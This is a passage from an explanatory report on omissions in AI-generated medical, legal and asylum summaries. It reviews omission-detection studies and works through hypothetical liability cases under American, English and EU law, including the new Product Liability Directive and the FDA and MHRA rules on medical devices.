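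The study used records of 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical center, containing 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's account of the stay and labeled whether the account included it. A much smaller model then learned from 3,500 of the admissions to predict these labels from a sentence's wording and context, including its section and how often it recurs in other notes. The remaining admissions were used for tuning and testing.

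The clinician review mentioned earlier covered AI summaries of 25 of the test admissions. For each summary, two clinicians saw the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a system in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence, without knowing which system had produced each candidate.

| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rating every sentence |
|---|---|---|
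| At least one clinician agreed | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Both clinicians agreed | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR's advantage was larger when both clinicians had to agree, which suggests its best candidates were clearer omissions. But each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context, which may have influenced the clinicians. The review also included no decoys, such as facts the summary already covered, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a candidate that wasn't an omission.

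The review measured how many of the candidates were real omissions, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. OmitEHR's limit of 100 sentences could exclude a lot, since on average those 100 contained only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had labeled as included in the clinician's account. Many of the excluded sentences probably repeat the same facts, but OmitEHR never checks whether the summary covers them.

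OmitEHR is also trained on the earlier summaries that clinicians wrote, so it will tend to rank low whatever they seldom mentioned or often forgot. An AI summarizer trained on similar summaries may leave out the same facts, and then the reader would not learn of them from either the summary or the detector.

The labels also add some error. GPT-5-mini agreed with two clinicians on about 70% of a sample of sentences, while the clinicians agreed with each other on 81%.

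Checking a summary with OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents, about a sixth as much as having a model rate every sentence. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) presents an even lighter method, EmbedKDECheck, which doesn't need a large language model. It represents words as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then uses anomaly detection to find parts of the source that have no close match in the summary. The paper reports satisfactory results on a French medical dataset that medical experts had validated. But EmbedKDECheck doesn't estimate clinical importance, as Lin and colleagues point out, so it could flag an irrelevant detail, such as a trip to Vermont, as readily as a low hemoglobin.

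### Setting a limit on missed omissions

None of these detectors tells a hospital how many omissions it will miss. CARE, which Bedi and colleagues released in June 2026, tries to limit that number. GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance and for whether the summary covers it. CARE averages the ratings and shows a sentence *u* to the clinician if it passes two thresholds:

importance(u) ≥ τ and non-coverage(u) ≥ γ

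Raising either threshold gives the clinician less to read but lets more omissions through. For each document, the loss is the share of true omissions that CARE fails to show:

L(τ, γ) = omissions not shown ÷ all omissions

If a document has no omissions, its loss is zero. CARE's guarantee concerns the average loss over all documents of the same kind, written E[L]:

Pr(E[L(τ, γ)] ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Bedi and colleagues set α to 0.15 and δ to 0.05, so the method has at least a 95% chance of choosing thresholds that miss, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions.

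CARE chooses the thresholds using documents whose omissions GPT-5 has labeled. It tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that show the most sentences, and stops at the first pair that it can't certify as meeting the target. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that gives clinicians the least to read. It has to test the two thresholds together. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added an untested coverage threshold, the average loss was 19% to 50%, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 10% when they tested both together.

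The guarantee doesn't prevent CARE from missing serious omissions, because it counts every omission equally. If a summary has 20 omissions, a loss of 15% means that CARE misses three, and one of them could be the patient's anaphylaxis after penicillin. In the three collections of long documents, CARE missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of documents. The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels and applies only to documents like those used to set the thresholds. Bedi and colleagues also measured the loss using two clinicians' labels for a small set of consultation notes. It was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0%, which is over the limit, by the other's.

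CARE also gives clinicians so much of a long record to read that they gain little from the summary. It showed them 26% to 29% of the source sentences for short documents and 62% to 72% for long ones. In one collection of hospital discharge records, this came to 236 sentences out of an average of 358, or about two-thirds of the record.

Much of this workload comes from the labels. GPT-5 had labeled 61% of the sentences in those discharge records as important and missing from the summary. A summary a tenth as long as its source could not include them all, so by this definition nearly any short summary would have hundreds of omissions. A stricter definition of importance, such as counting only facts that could change a decision, might solve this problem, but better thresholds can't.

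Bedi and colleagues also tested whether CARE helps reviewers. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of consultation notes and hospital summaries, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. They highlighted important information that was missing and edited the summaries. Omission coverage, the share of omissions that either the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged, was 50.4% without CARE and 79.0% with it. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way.

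The 79.0% includes the 56.7% of omissions that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag, and another 22.3% that CARE missed but clinicians found. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, and no clinician scored the edited summaries. An automated check found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE.

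## Professional liability of clinicians, lawyers and officials

A patient who is injured or a client who loses money because a summary left something out would usually sue for negligence. They would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, as in any malpractice case. Someone whose asylum claim fails because of an omission would instead ask a court to set the decision aside as unlawful.

### A blood thinner missing before surgery

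In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old bus driver is due to have a hip replaced. She tells the doctor at the hospital's preoperative clinic that a cardiologist elsewhere has just put her on apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting). Patients normally stop taking such drugs a few days before a major operation. The hospital's AI scribe drafts a note that lists her blood pressure tablets but not the apixaban, and the clinic doctor signs it. The surgeon relies on the note, so nobody tells her to stop the drug. She bleeds heavily, needs a second operation and misses four months of work.

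Duty is the easiest element to prove. Both doctors were treating her, so both owed her a duty of reasonable care. American courts have held that this duty includes keeping competent records, as Unutzer explains in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*.

Breach means falling below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor. That standard doesn't require perfect notes, so the scribe's mistake doesn't automatically put the clinic doctor in breach. But signing a medication list that omits the drug would be hard to defend, because the clinic doctor heard the patient mention it and anyone preparing a patient for surgery should know that it matters. The surgeon never heard the conversation, so the case against the surgeon depends on whether a competent surgeon would have asked the patient about blood thinners instead of relying on the note.

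To prove causation, the patient has to show that a complete note would have led someone to stop the drug, and that stopping it would probably have prevented the bleeding. Suppose 6 in 100 patients bleed this badly if they have the operation while taking apixaban, compared with 2 in 100 who stop it in time. Stopping the drug would then have prevented four of every six such bleeds, so it would more likely than not have prevented hers. If only 3 in 100 bled this badly while taking the drug, stopping it would have prevented one in three of those bleeds, and she would probably lose unless other evidence linked her bleeding to the drug. Some American states let patients claim for a lost chance of a better outcome, but English courts generally don't.

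The surgeon's failure to ask about blood thinners would not necessarily excuse the clinic doctor, who could foresee that a surgeon would rely on the note. A court could hold both liable and divide the damages between them.

The damage in this case includes the second operation, the pain and the lost wages. If a nurse had found the apixaban that morning and the hospital had postponed the operation, the clinic doctor would have been just as careless, but the patient would have had little or nothing to claim for. Malpractice cases can therefore reveal only a small share of consequential omissions.

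### The signer, the later reader and the hospital

Using a scribe, whether human or AI, doesn't change who is responsible for the note. According to Unutzer, Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for older people, requires the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record. The signature identifies who is responsible for the note.

Doctors who rely on a note or summary have to show later that their reliance was reasonable. English courts apply the test from *Bolam* (1957), under which doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that the practice must also have a logical basis.

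*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies these tests to diagnostic AI. Berz argues that doctors are normally acting reasonably when they rely on a tool endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and technologies for England's health service. They lose some of this protection if they ignore the tool's stated limits or use it for something it wasn't designed to do. Berz also considers tools meant mainly to save time riskier to rely on than tools meant to improve diagnosis.

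Most summary tools are meant to save time, so an endorsement might protect a surgeon less than it would protect a radiologist using a cancer detector. A surgeon who knows that a chart summary covers at most 30 notes would also have trouble arguing that its medication list seemed complete.

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. A patient could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example by buying the scribe without testing it or leaving doctors too little time to check notes. Berz thinks institutions should share the burden of justifying a tool's use, because individual clinicians can't assess a complex system alone. A hospital that made accuracy only 4% of the score when choosing a scribe, as Ontario's procurement agency did, might struggle to show that it had chosen carefully.

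Experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive recommend that hospitals run a pilot first, keep auditing notes afterwards, and have clinicians review each note while they still remember the visit. They also suggest prompts in the record system to confirm medications, doses and allergies, which might have caught the missing apixaban. Audits could also create legal risks, because a hospital that found its scribe was dropping medications and kept using it unchanged could no longer say it didn't know.

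Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, and none seems to have become public since. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer at the consulting firm Huron, warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such lawsuits move slowly through the courts.

The publicly known lawsuits are about privacy, not missing content. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* describes a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over recordings that the scribe vendor Abridge allegedly used to improve its products. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* covers a suit in which patients say that providers used Abridge without proper consent.

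Unutzer considers the risk of liability from any one note low, because the AI has to make a significant error, the doctor has to miss it, the note has to fall below the standard of care, and the patient has to suffer harm as a result. But hospitals produce many notes. If one note in 1,000 had a serious omission, doctors missed two-thirds of these, and one in 100 of the missed omissions injured someone, a million notes would lead to about seven injuries. Unutzer expects the risk to be greater where patients often change doctors, because each new doctor depends more on earlier doctors' notes.

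### Proving what the patient said

The bus driver also has to prove that she mentioned the apixaban. The signed note doesn't include it, and the clinic doctor may not remember one conversation from months ago. A recording would settle the matter, but she may have no right to a copy.

One American court has ruled on whether patients are entitled to recordings made by AI scribes. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports that in March 2026 a scribe recorded Gail Renee Raphael's last visit with her primary care doctor. Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes it as a video or phone visit with The Vancouver Clinic in Washington state. They discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find Raphael a rheumatologist before the doctor said she was withdrawing from Raphael's care. Raphael asked the court to order the clinic to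 give her the recording.

Washington's medical records law gives patients a right to see and copy their recorded health information, except information that a provider compiles and uses solely for certain purposes, including administrative ones. On August 7, in *Raphael v. Mantei*, a Clark County Superior Court judge ruled that a clinic did not have to disclose a recording used to help physicians prepare the written record, because that purpose was administrative.

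The American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' group, had supported the clinic's position together with Washington's medical and hospital associations. They compared the recording to dictation or handwritten notes, which doctors use temporarily while preparing the official record. The comparison is weaker for omissions, because handwritten notes contain only what the doctor chose to write down, while a recording also captures what the doctor and the software missed.

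The ruling is a trial court's interpretation of one state's statute and doesn't bind other courts. Raphael did not claim that the note omitted anything. The judge decided what a patient can demand under the records law, not what a clinic must hand over in a malpractice suit, where courts can order each side to produce evidence. The associations also argued that such recordings should be protected from those orders. Even if courts reject that argument, a patient who can't hear the recording before suing has to decide whether to sue without knowing what it contains.

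The recording may also no longer exist. *The Rise of AI Scribes*, by the Canadian law firm Aird & Berlis, advises health-care providers to find out whether their vendor destroys the audio after transcription. It also suggests considering whether they need to keep everything a scribe creates, because it is a privacy principle to keep no more data than necessary. Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy but may destroy the only proof of an omission.

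Courts can sometimes hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. Berz describes two English cases. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to carry out required noise assessments, so the court viewed the injured worker's evidence more favorably. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, a call log was missing, but the defendant had no duty to preserve it, so the court refused to draw the conclusion the patient wanted. A clinic that deletes recordings would therefore be in a stronger position if courts regard them as temporary aids that it has no duty to keep.

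Chart summaries that aren't saved in the patient's record, like Epic's at UCLA, raise a similar problem. A patient whose surgeon relied on one might be unable to show what it had left out. Running the tool again might not help, because a model can produce a different summary each time.

### Lawyers and the missed clause

The American Bar Association, whose model conduct rules most states have adapted, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists competence, supervision, communication with clients and candor toward courts among the opinion's main themes. The opinion doesn't bind lawyers, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, but state regulators enforce their own versions of the rules it interprets.

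Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all, provided that they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found the summaries accurate.

A small test of a summarization tool can easily miss a rare omission. If the tool leaves an important exception out of its summaries of 5% of contracts, a lawyer who checks 20 contracts has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking 60 would reduce that to about 5%. The lawyer also has to read each contract closely enough to notice a missing exception, and the results are weak evidence about contracts of a different kind.

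The equivalent rules in England and Wales don't mention AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct requires competent service, and solicitors who supervise others remain accountable for their work. A partner could therefore be held accountable for the work of a junior colleague who trusted an incomplete summary. The Bar Standards Board sets similar competence standards for barristers.

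Breaking a conduct rule can lead to discipline, but a client who wants compensation has to prove negligence. Suppose the customer in the invented software contract had asked an outside lawyer about the supplier's $350,000 offer, and the lawyer had read only the AI summary, missed the exception in clause 19 for confidentiality breaches, and recommended accepting. The lawyer clearly owed the customer a duty. Breach would be fairly easy to show, because a competent lawyer would know that liability caps often have exceptions and would check the contract for them.

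The customer's loss is harder to determine. Its claim was worth up to $3 million and it received $350,000, but if the supplier could have paid only $1 million, the customer lost at most $650,000 through the bad advice. The result may also have depended on whether the supplier would have improved its offer, in which case English courts can value the lost chance. A 60% chance of recovering $3 million is worth $1.8 million, so after subtracting the $350,000, the customer could claim about $1.45 million. American courts more often require the client to prove that it would probably have done better with competent advice.

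The duty of candor applies to what a lawyer tells a court. The American model rule mainly forbids knowingly false statements, so a lawyer who was unaware of an omission might not have broken it. The lawyer would still have to correct any false statement of material fact they had made to the court once they learned it was false. The English solicitors' code also forbids misleading the court by omission.

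English law is stricter when only one side is present, as in an urgent application to freeze someone's assets. The applicant must disclose all the important facts, including those that proper inquiries would have uncovered. If an AI summary of the client's files left out a document that helped the other side, the court could cancel the order even if nobody meant to hide anything.

Courts have penalized many lawyers for citing cases that AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for this. In June 2025, the High Court in London referred lawyers to their regulators in two cases involving false citations. These decisions confirm that lawyers must check AI output, but they concern fabrications. No comparable decision about an omission from an AI summary is publicly known.

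That doesn't mean omissions are rare. A judge or opposing lawyer can easily expose an invented citation, but the other side may benefit from keeping quiet about a missed clause. In the software dispute, the supplier had no reason to tell the customer about clause 19.

### Officials who decide asylum claims

The fullest legal analysis of an AI summary tool is *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026), which covers the tool that the UK Home Office uses for asylum interviews. It is a legal opinion, not a court ruling. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, commissioned it from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, who relied on public information.

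Officials must consider all relevant evidence, including what the claimant said, and the barristers argue that having an AI tool process it isn't enough. Suppose a woman says on page 31 of her interview that the police detained her brother for his politics, and the summary omits this. If the official refuses her claim based on the summary, a court could set the refusal aside because the official ignored relevant evidence. The Home Office would normally have to decide the claim again, but the official would not usually have to pay damages.

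An omission may be easier to prove here than in the hospital case, because there is a written transcript. The barristers also cite case law under which officials' reasons must show that they properly considered every factor in the claimant's favor. A refusal letter that did not mention the brother would be evidence that the official had overlooked him.

The barristers also conclude that, as a matter of fairness, claimants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and to see the summary. They think that failing to tell claimants is likely to be unlawful. They apply this reasoning most strongly to interview summaries because these contain sensitive information that the claimant is well placed to correct, as quoted in EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*.

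They also argue that the Home Office has a duty to investigate the tool itself. Under the *Tameside* principle, named after a 1976 case, public bodies must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before making a decision. The barristers say this means measuring how often the tool's summaries are inaccurate and whether they make decisions worse, testing for bias, and considering alternatives. They say the Home Office should then keep monitoring the tool in use.

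The Home Office's main defense is that officials still have to read the whole transcript. It made this argument in a freedom of information reply quoted in the opinion, saying it would not tell claimants about the tool because the summary was only an additional aid. The minister Alex Norris gave Parliament a similar answer in April. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office, answering another parliamentary question, confirmed it had not followed the principles in the government's own AI Playbook and referred to the pilots in its explanation.

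The barristers accept that if officials read everything, using a summary as an aid creates no problem with relevant considerations. So that part of the dispute depends on whether they do. The pilot's average saving of 23 minutes doesn't settle this, because a summary could save time by helping officials find their way through a transcript or by encouraging them to skip parts of it. The barristers were not satisfied that the Home Office had audits or technical measures to make sure officials read the original.

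If the official read the full transcript, the argument that claimants need to see the summary would also be weaker, since the official would have the correct evidence. But reading the summary first could still influence how the official understands the transcript, and a claimant who hadn't seen the summary would have no chance to object to it.

### Whether the reviewer should answer for omissions

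The case for holding the reviewer responsible is that they are professionally trained, can consult the source record and can refuse to sign or act. Clinicians and lawyers also owe duties directly to the patient or client, who probably had no say in the choice of tool. If a signature no longer meant that someone had checked the note, the patient might have nobody to hold responsible, especially where the vendor's contract leaves final decisions to doctors. Berz accepts that institutions should share the burden but says doctors must still be able to give reasons for their decisions.

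The opposing argument is that reviewers can't reliably do what the law expects of them. Physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, and a long record can take more than an hour to reread. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. The researchers noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

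In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they use as intended injures a patient. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a product that causes harmful errors. One of the AMA's examples is an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way of checking.

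The AMA represents the people who would benefit from these laws. It has also adopted a policy that AI tools should be used at the direction of the treating physician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The two positions are compatible if doctors control when to use a tool but can't see what it leaves out. They are harder to reconcile when the doctor was in the room and could have noticed the omission.

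Software that flags possible omissions could increase the reviewer's legal risk. Bettelheim describes research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which mock jurors considered malpractice cases against radiologists. When AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist then missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. For a missed lung cancer, 78.7% did. Both percentages were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

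Jurors might judge a doctor who dismissed a warning about missing apixaban just as harshly, although nobody seems to have tested this. If so, doctors might feel obliged to investigate every flag, including the many false alarms. Fewer mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, so hospitals that use these detectors have a reason to measure and record how often they raise false alarms.

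The negligence standard already allows for some of these difficulties, because it requires reasonable care rather than a perfect check. But it doesn't specify how much of a long record a reasonable doctor must read. If relying on summaries became accepted practice, a court applying *Bolam* and *Bolitho* might find that a surgeon who missed a fact had acted reasonably, and the injured patient could receive no compensation.

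A fairer division of liability might depend on what each person could realistically have checked. The clinic doctor would be liable for leaving out the apixaban, because he or she had heard about it minutes before. The surgeon would be liable for not asking about basics such as blood thinners and allergies. If the missing fact was buried in hundreds of old notes, the stronger claim would be against the hospital that gave its doctors the tool but no time to read the record.

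## Product liability and regulation of summary software

The bus driver could also sue the company that sold the hospital its AI scribe. She would have to show that the software was defective, but would not need to show that her doctor was careless. Regulators have produced little evidence to help her. No American or British regulator appears to check AI summaries for missing content before vendors sell them.

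### Defects and warnings in American law

American product liability law covers mistakes in manufacturing, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. A claim about an omission would usually allege an unsafe design or an inadequate warning.

In many states, a plaintiff who alleges an unsafe design has to describe a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury. For the bus driver, that might be a scribe that checks its own notes for missing facts. The pipeline that Fox and colleagues built does this cheaply, but it missed most of the notes that lacked a critical fact, so it would probably have missed the omission of apixaban too. Her lawyers could get better evidence by running the pipeline on her note, if someone had kept the transcript.

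Vendors can warn clinicians to review every draft, but a general warning doesn't show them where to look. A surgeon would learn much more from a chart summary headed "Based on 30 of 412 notes, the oldest from March 2025". A vendor that knew about such a limit would be in a weaker legal position if it hadn't disclosed it.

A plaintiff suing under strict product liability would first have to persuade the court that the summary software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might be like the charts.

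In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court agreed that a landing chart was defective although all its figures were correct. Two drawings on the chart appeared to have the same scale, but one covered 3 miles and the other 15. By the same reasoning, a summary could be defective even if every sentence in it was true, though no court seems to have decided this.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot app's design go ahead, but not claims about the ideas the app expressed. The bus driver would therefore do better to criticize how the scribe selects and checks facts than the wording of one note.

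Someone who has only lost money can rarely recover it through product liability, because most states exclude purely financial losses. The customer in the invented software contract would usually have to rely on its agreement with the vendor of the summary tool. Such agreements often disclaim warranties and cap damages, and American courts generally enforce these terms between businesses. The bus driver never agreed to the scribe vendor's terms, so those terms wouldn't normally limit her claim. They might still require the hospital to reimburse the vendor for any damages the vendor paid her.

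### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product, whether it is installed or run in the cloud, and makes developers liable for defective software even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. A vendor could bring an older AI scribe under the new rules by modifying it substantially. Replacing its language model might count as a substantial modification if the change created a new risk that the vendor's original risk assessment had not foreseen.

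Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. As of late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't use the Directive itself to sue a private company.

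Vendors may also be able to avoid liability because the Directive's preamble excludes "information" from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old rules in *Krone* (2021), holding that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A vendor could argue that an incomplete summary is also just faulty information. No court has settled the question, but the better argument seems to be that the patient is complaining about the software that wrote the summary, since the preamble recognizes that software can cause damage "through its execution".

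Under the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A single omission wouldn't automatically meet this test, because nobody expects a summary to include everything. But courts have to consider the foreseeable uses of a product, including use by people who aren't concentrating. According to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor that could foresee busy doctors signing notes after a glance therefore couldn't rely only on an instruction to check the notes.

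A court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm fails to do so. The preamble gives smoke alarms as an example, and the same reasoning might apply to an omission detector that fails to flag an allergy left out of a summary.

### Proving the defect

If the bus driver had had her operation in an EU country that had adopted the new rules, she would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the Directive would help her obtain evidence. Once she showed that her claim was plausible, the court could order the vendor to disclose relevant material. She might ask for its test results, complaints from other hospitals about missing drugs, and the log of how the software produced her note. The court could protect trade secrets, but it could also make the vendor present technical evidence in an understandable form.

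The court would presume that the scribe was defective if the vendor failed to disclose what it should, or if the scribe had obviously malfunctioned or had broken mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury. The last two grounds don't suit most omissions, because a note that lacks one drug looks normal and a scribe that isn't a medical device has fewer safety rules to break.

She might have more success with a presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, for example because they are technically complex. She would then need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely, without having to explain how the model works. The vendor could still rebut the presumption, perhaps with medical evidence that she would have bled anyway.

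These rules can't recover a deleted recording, because a defendant has to disclose only evidence it has. If the hospital kept the audio and she sued only the vendor, she would have to use national law to get it, since the Directive doesn't cover disclosure by third parties.

The vendor could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult, because researchers have published studies of omissions in AI medical summaries since at least 2023. Reed Smith notes that Finland doesn't allow this defense.

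### Why an injured patient is better placed than a client

The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The table compares the bus driver with the customer that accepted $350,000 for a $3 million claim, assuming that EU law applied to both.

| | Bus driver | Software customer |
|---|---|---|
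| Can this claimant use the Directive? | Yes | No, because it is a company |
| Does the Directive cover the loss? | Yes, including lost wages | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Can the vendor's contract limit the claim? | No | Often, if the customer sues under that contract |
| Does a professional's failure to check matter? | It doesn't reduce what the vendor owes her | The vendor could argue that the customer should have read clause 19 |

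A tenant who lost a deposit because a summary left out a deadline would, like the customer, have a purely financial loss, which the Directive does not cover even for individuals. The Directive leaves other claims under national law intact, so the tenant and the customer could both still sue for breach of contract or negligence where national law allowed it.

The vendor might be able to recover part of the bus driver's compensation from the hospital, depending on national law. A hospital that built its own summary tool could also be liable as the manufacturer, because the Directive's definition includes organizations that develop products for their own use.

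### Silence and half-truths

A client who can't use product liability law might claim misrepresentation instead. Under American common law, saying nothing usually isn't a misrepresentation, but a half-truth can be. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, treats a statement as fraudulent if it is true as far as it goes but the speaker knows or believes it is misleading because it leaves out something important.

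The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a securities case. Investors complained that Macquarie, which owned a fuel storage business, had not disclosed how much of its storage held a high-sulfur oil that new shipping rules threatened. The court held unanimously that investors can't sue for a pure omission under the rule at issue, but can sue for a half-truth. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The decision interprets a single securities rule, so it doesn't govern claims about contract or medical summaries.

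By this distinction, a summary that states a rule without its exception looks like a half-truth. If a contract exempts confidentiality claims from its liability cap, a summary that says only "The supplier's liability is capped at twelve months' fees" misleads anyone with such a claim. A summary that never mentioned liability would be closer to silence.

An omission can also mislead when the format suggests that nothing was left out. If a note lists only aspirin under "Allergies", a reader will assume that the patient has no other known allergies. A client could go further and argue that a document titled "Key terms" implies that no key term is missing. If courts accepted this argument, most consequential omissions from such documents would be half-truths. Vendors would reply that everybody knows a summary is incomplete.

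No publicly known ruling decides whether an AI summary can be a half-truth in this sense. Fraud would be hard to prove because it depends on what somebody knew. Nobody at the vendor had read clause 19, and courts have no settled way of attributing knowledge to a language model.

Negligent misrepresentation requires only carelessness. Under the *Restatement*, a business can be liable for financial losses if it carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their transactions and they justifiably rely on it. The software customer would have to persuade a court that a half-truth counts as false and that the vendor supplied information rather than just a tool. It would also have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on one sentence when it had the whole contract. The customer would have an easier claim against an outside lawyer who passed the summary on to it.

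The *Restatement* has a separate rule for false information that is given carelessly and leads to physical harm. The rule can protect people who never saw the information, such as a patient whose surgeon relied on it. It might help the bus driver if a court refused to treat the scribe as a product.

### When a summary tool is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA issued its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on 29 January, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance explains when software that helps clinicians make decisions falls outside the device definition. Broadly, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a professional's decisions without directing them, and must let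 the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the functions that can fall outside the definition.

The independent review condition is the most relevant to omissions. The FDA advises that software should base its recommendations on inputs that omit no material information, and that it should flag missing inputs. One example is a kidney failure tool that alerts the clinician when expected information is missing from the record. By this standard, a chart summary tool that reads only 30 notes should disclose that limit. But the advice concerns inputs, so a tool could follow it and still leave out of its summary an anaphylaxis recorded in the notes it read.

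The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Chart summaries in emergency departments could therefore count as devices if the agency regards them as decision support.

It is unclear whether the FDA's guidance applies to summary software. The law firm Covington pointed out that the 6 January version did not address AI directly, and that the FDA had earlier described some clinical documentation software as administrative support, which would not have to meet the guidance's conditions. The guidance also isn't binding. It only helps to sort software into devices and non-devices, and it has no test for whether a summary is complete.

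Britain has moved away from its 2025 position. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), first published that April, treated summarization by generative AI as a reason to regard a scribe as a medical device. Suppliers had to register their product in Class I, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS's list of scribe suppliers, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*.

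On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. It concludes that software is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to summarize a consultation for a clinician to review. The same applies to software that drafts discharge summaries from the patient's record. NHS England revised its own guidance the same day.

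Whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarizes becomes a medical device because its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". An identical scribe without that claim is not a device, although it would leave out the same facts. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't keep a product from being a device if its vendor makes medical claims elsewhere.

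Some omission detectors may also fall outside the device rules. Another MHRA example is software that organizes information from a consultation and prompts the clinician about data that may be missing. This software is not a device if its maker doesn't intend it to produce new clinical information or recommendations.

The Royal College of Physicians was concerned by the decision, while the technology industry association techUK, in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), welcomed the clarity. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) describes the guidance as clarifying how the MHRA already applied the law. Both views are reasonable, since the NHS changed its entry requirement without any change in the law.

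Less has changed for omissions than the dispute suggests. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification from an independent body, so a vendor could have registered a summarizing scribe in Class I without anyone outside the company counting its omissions. Device status did bring legal duties to monitor a product after sale, and that monitoring might have revealed a pattern of allergies missing from summaries.

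Hospitals now have to do more themselves to make sure AI scribes are safe. In a joint letter with the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England reminded hospitals that they are responsible for deploying scribes safely and that users must review the output. It also recommended contracts that let hospitals monitor a scribe's performance, including when the vendor updates the model. A hospital could use such a contract to require tests for omissions, but the letter sets no standard for missing content.

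### Safety inquiries and missing incident reports

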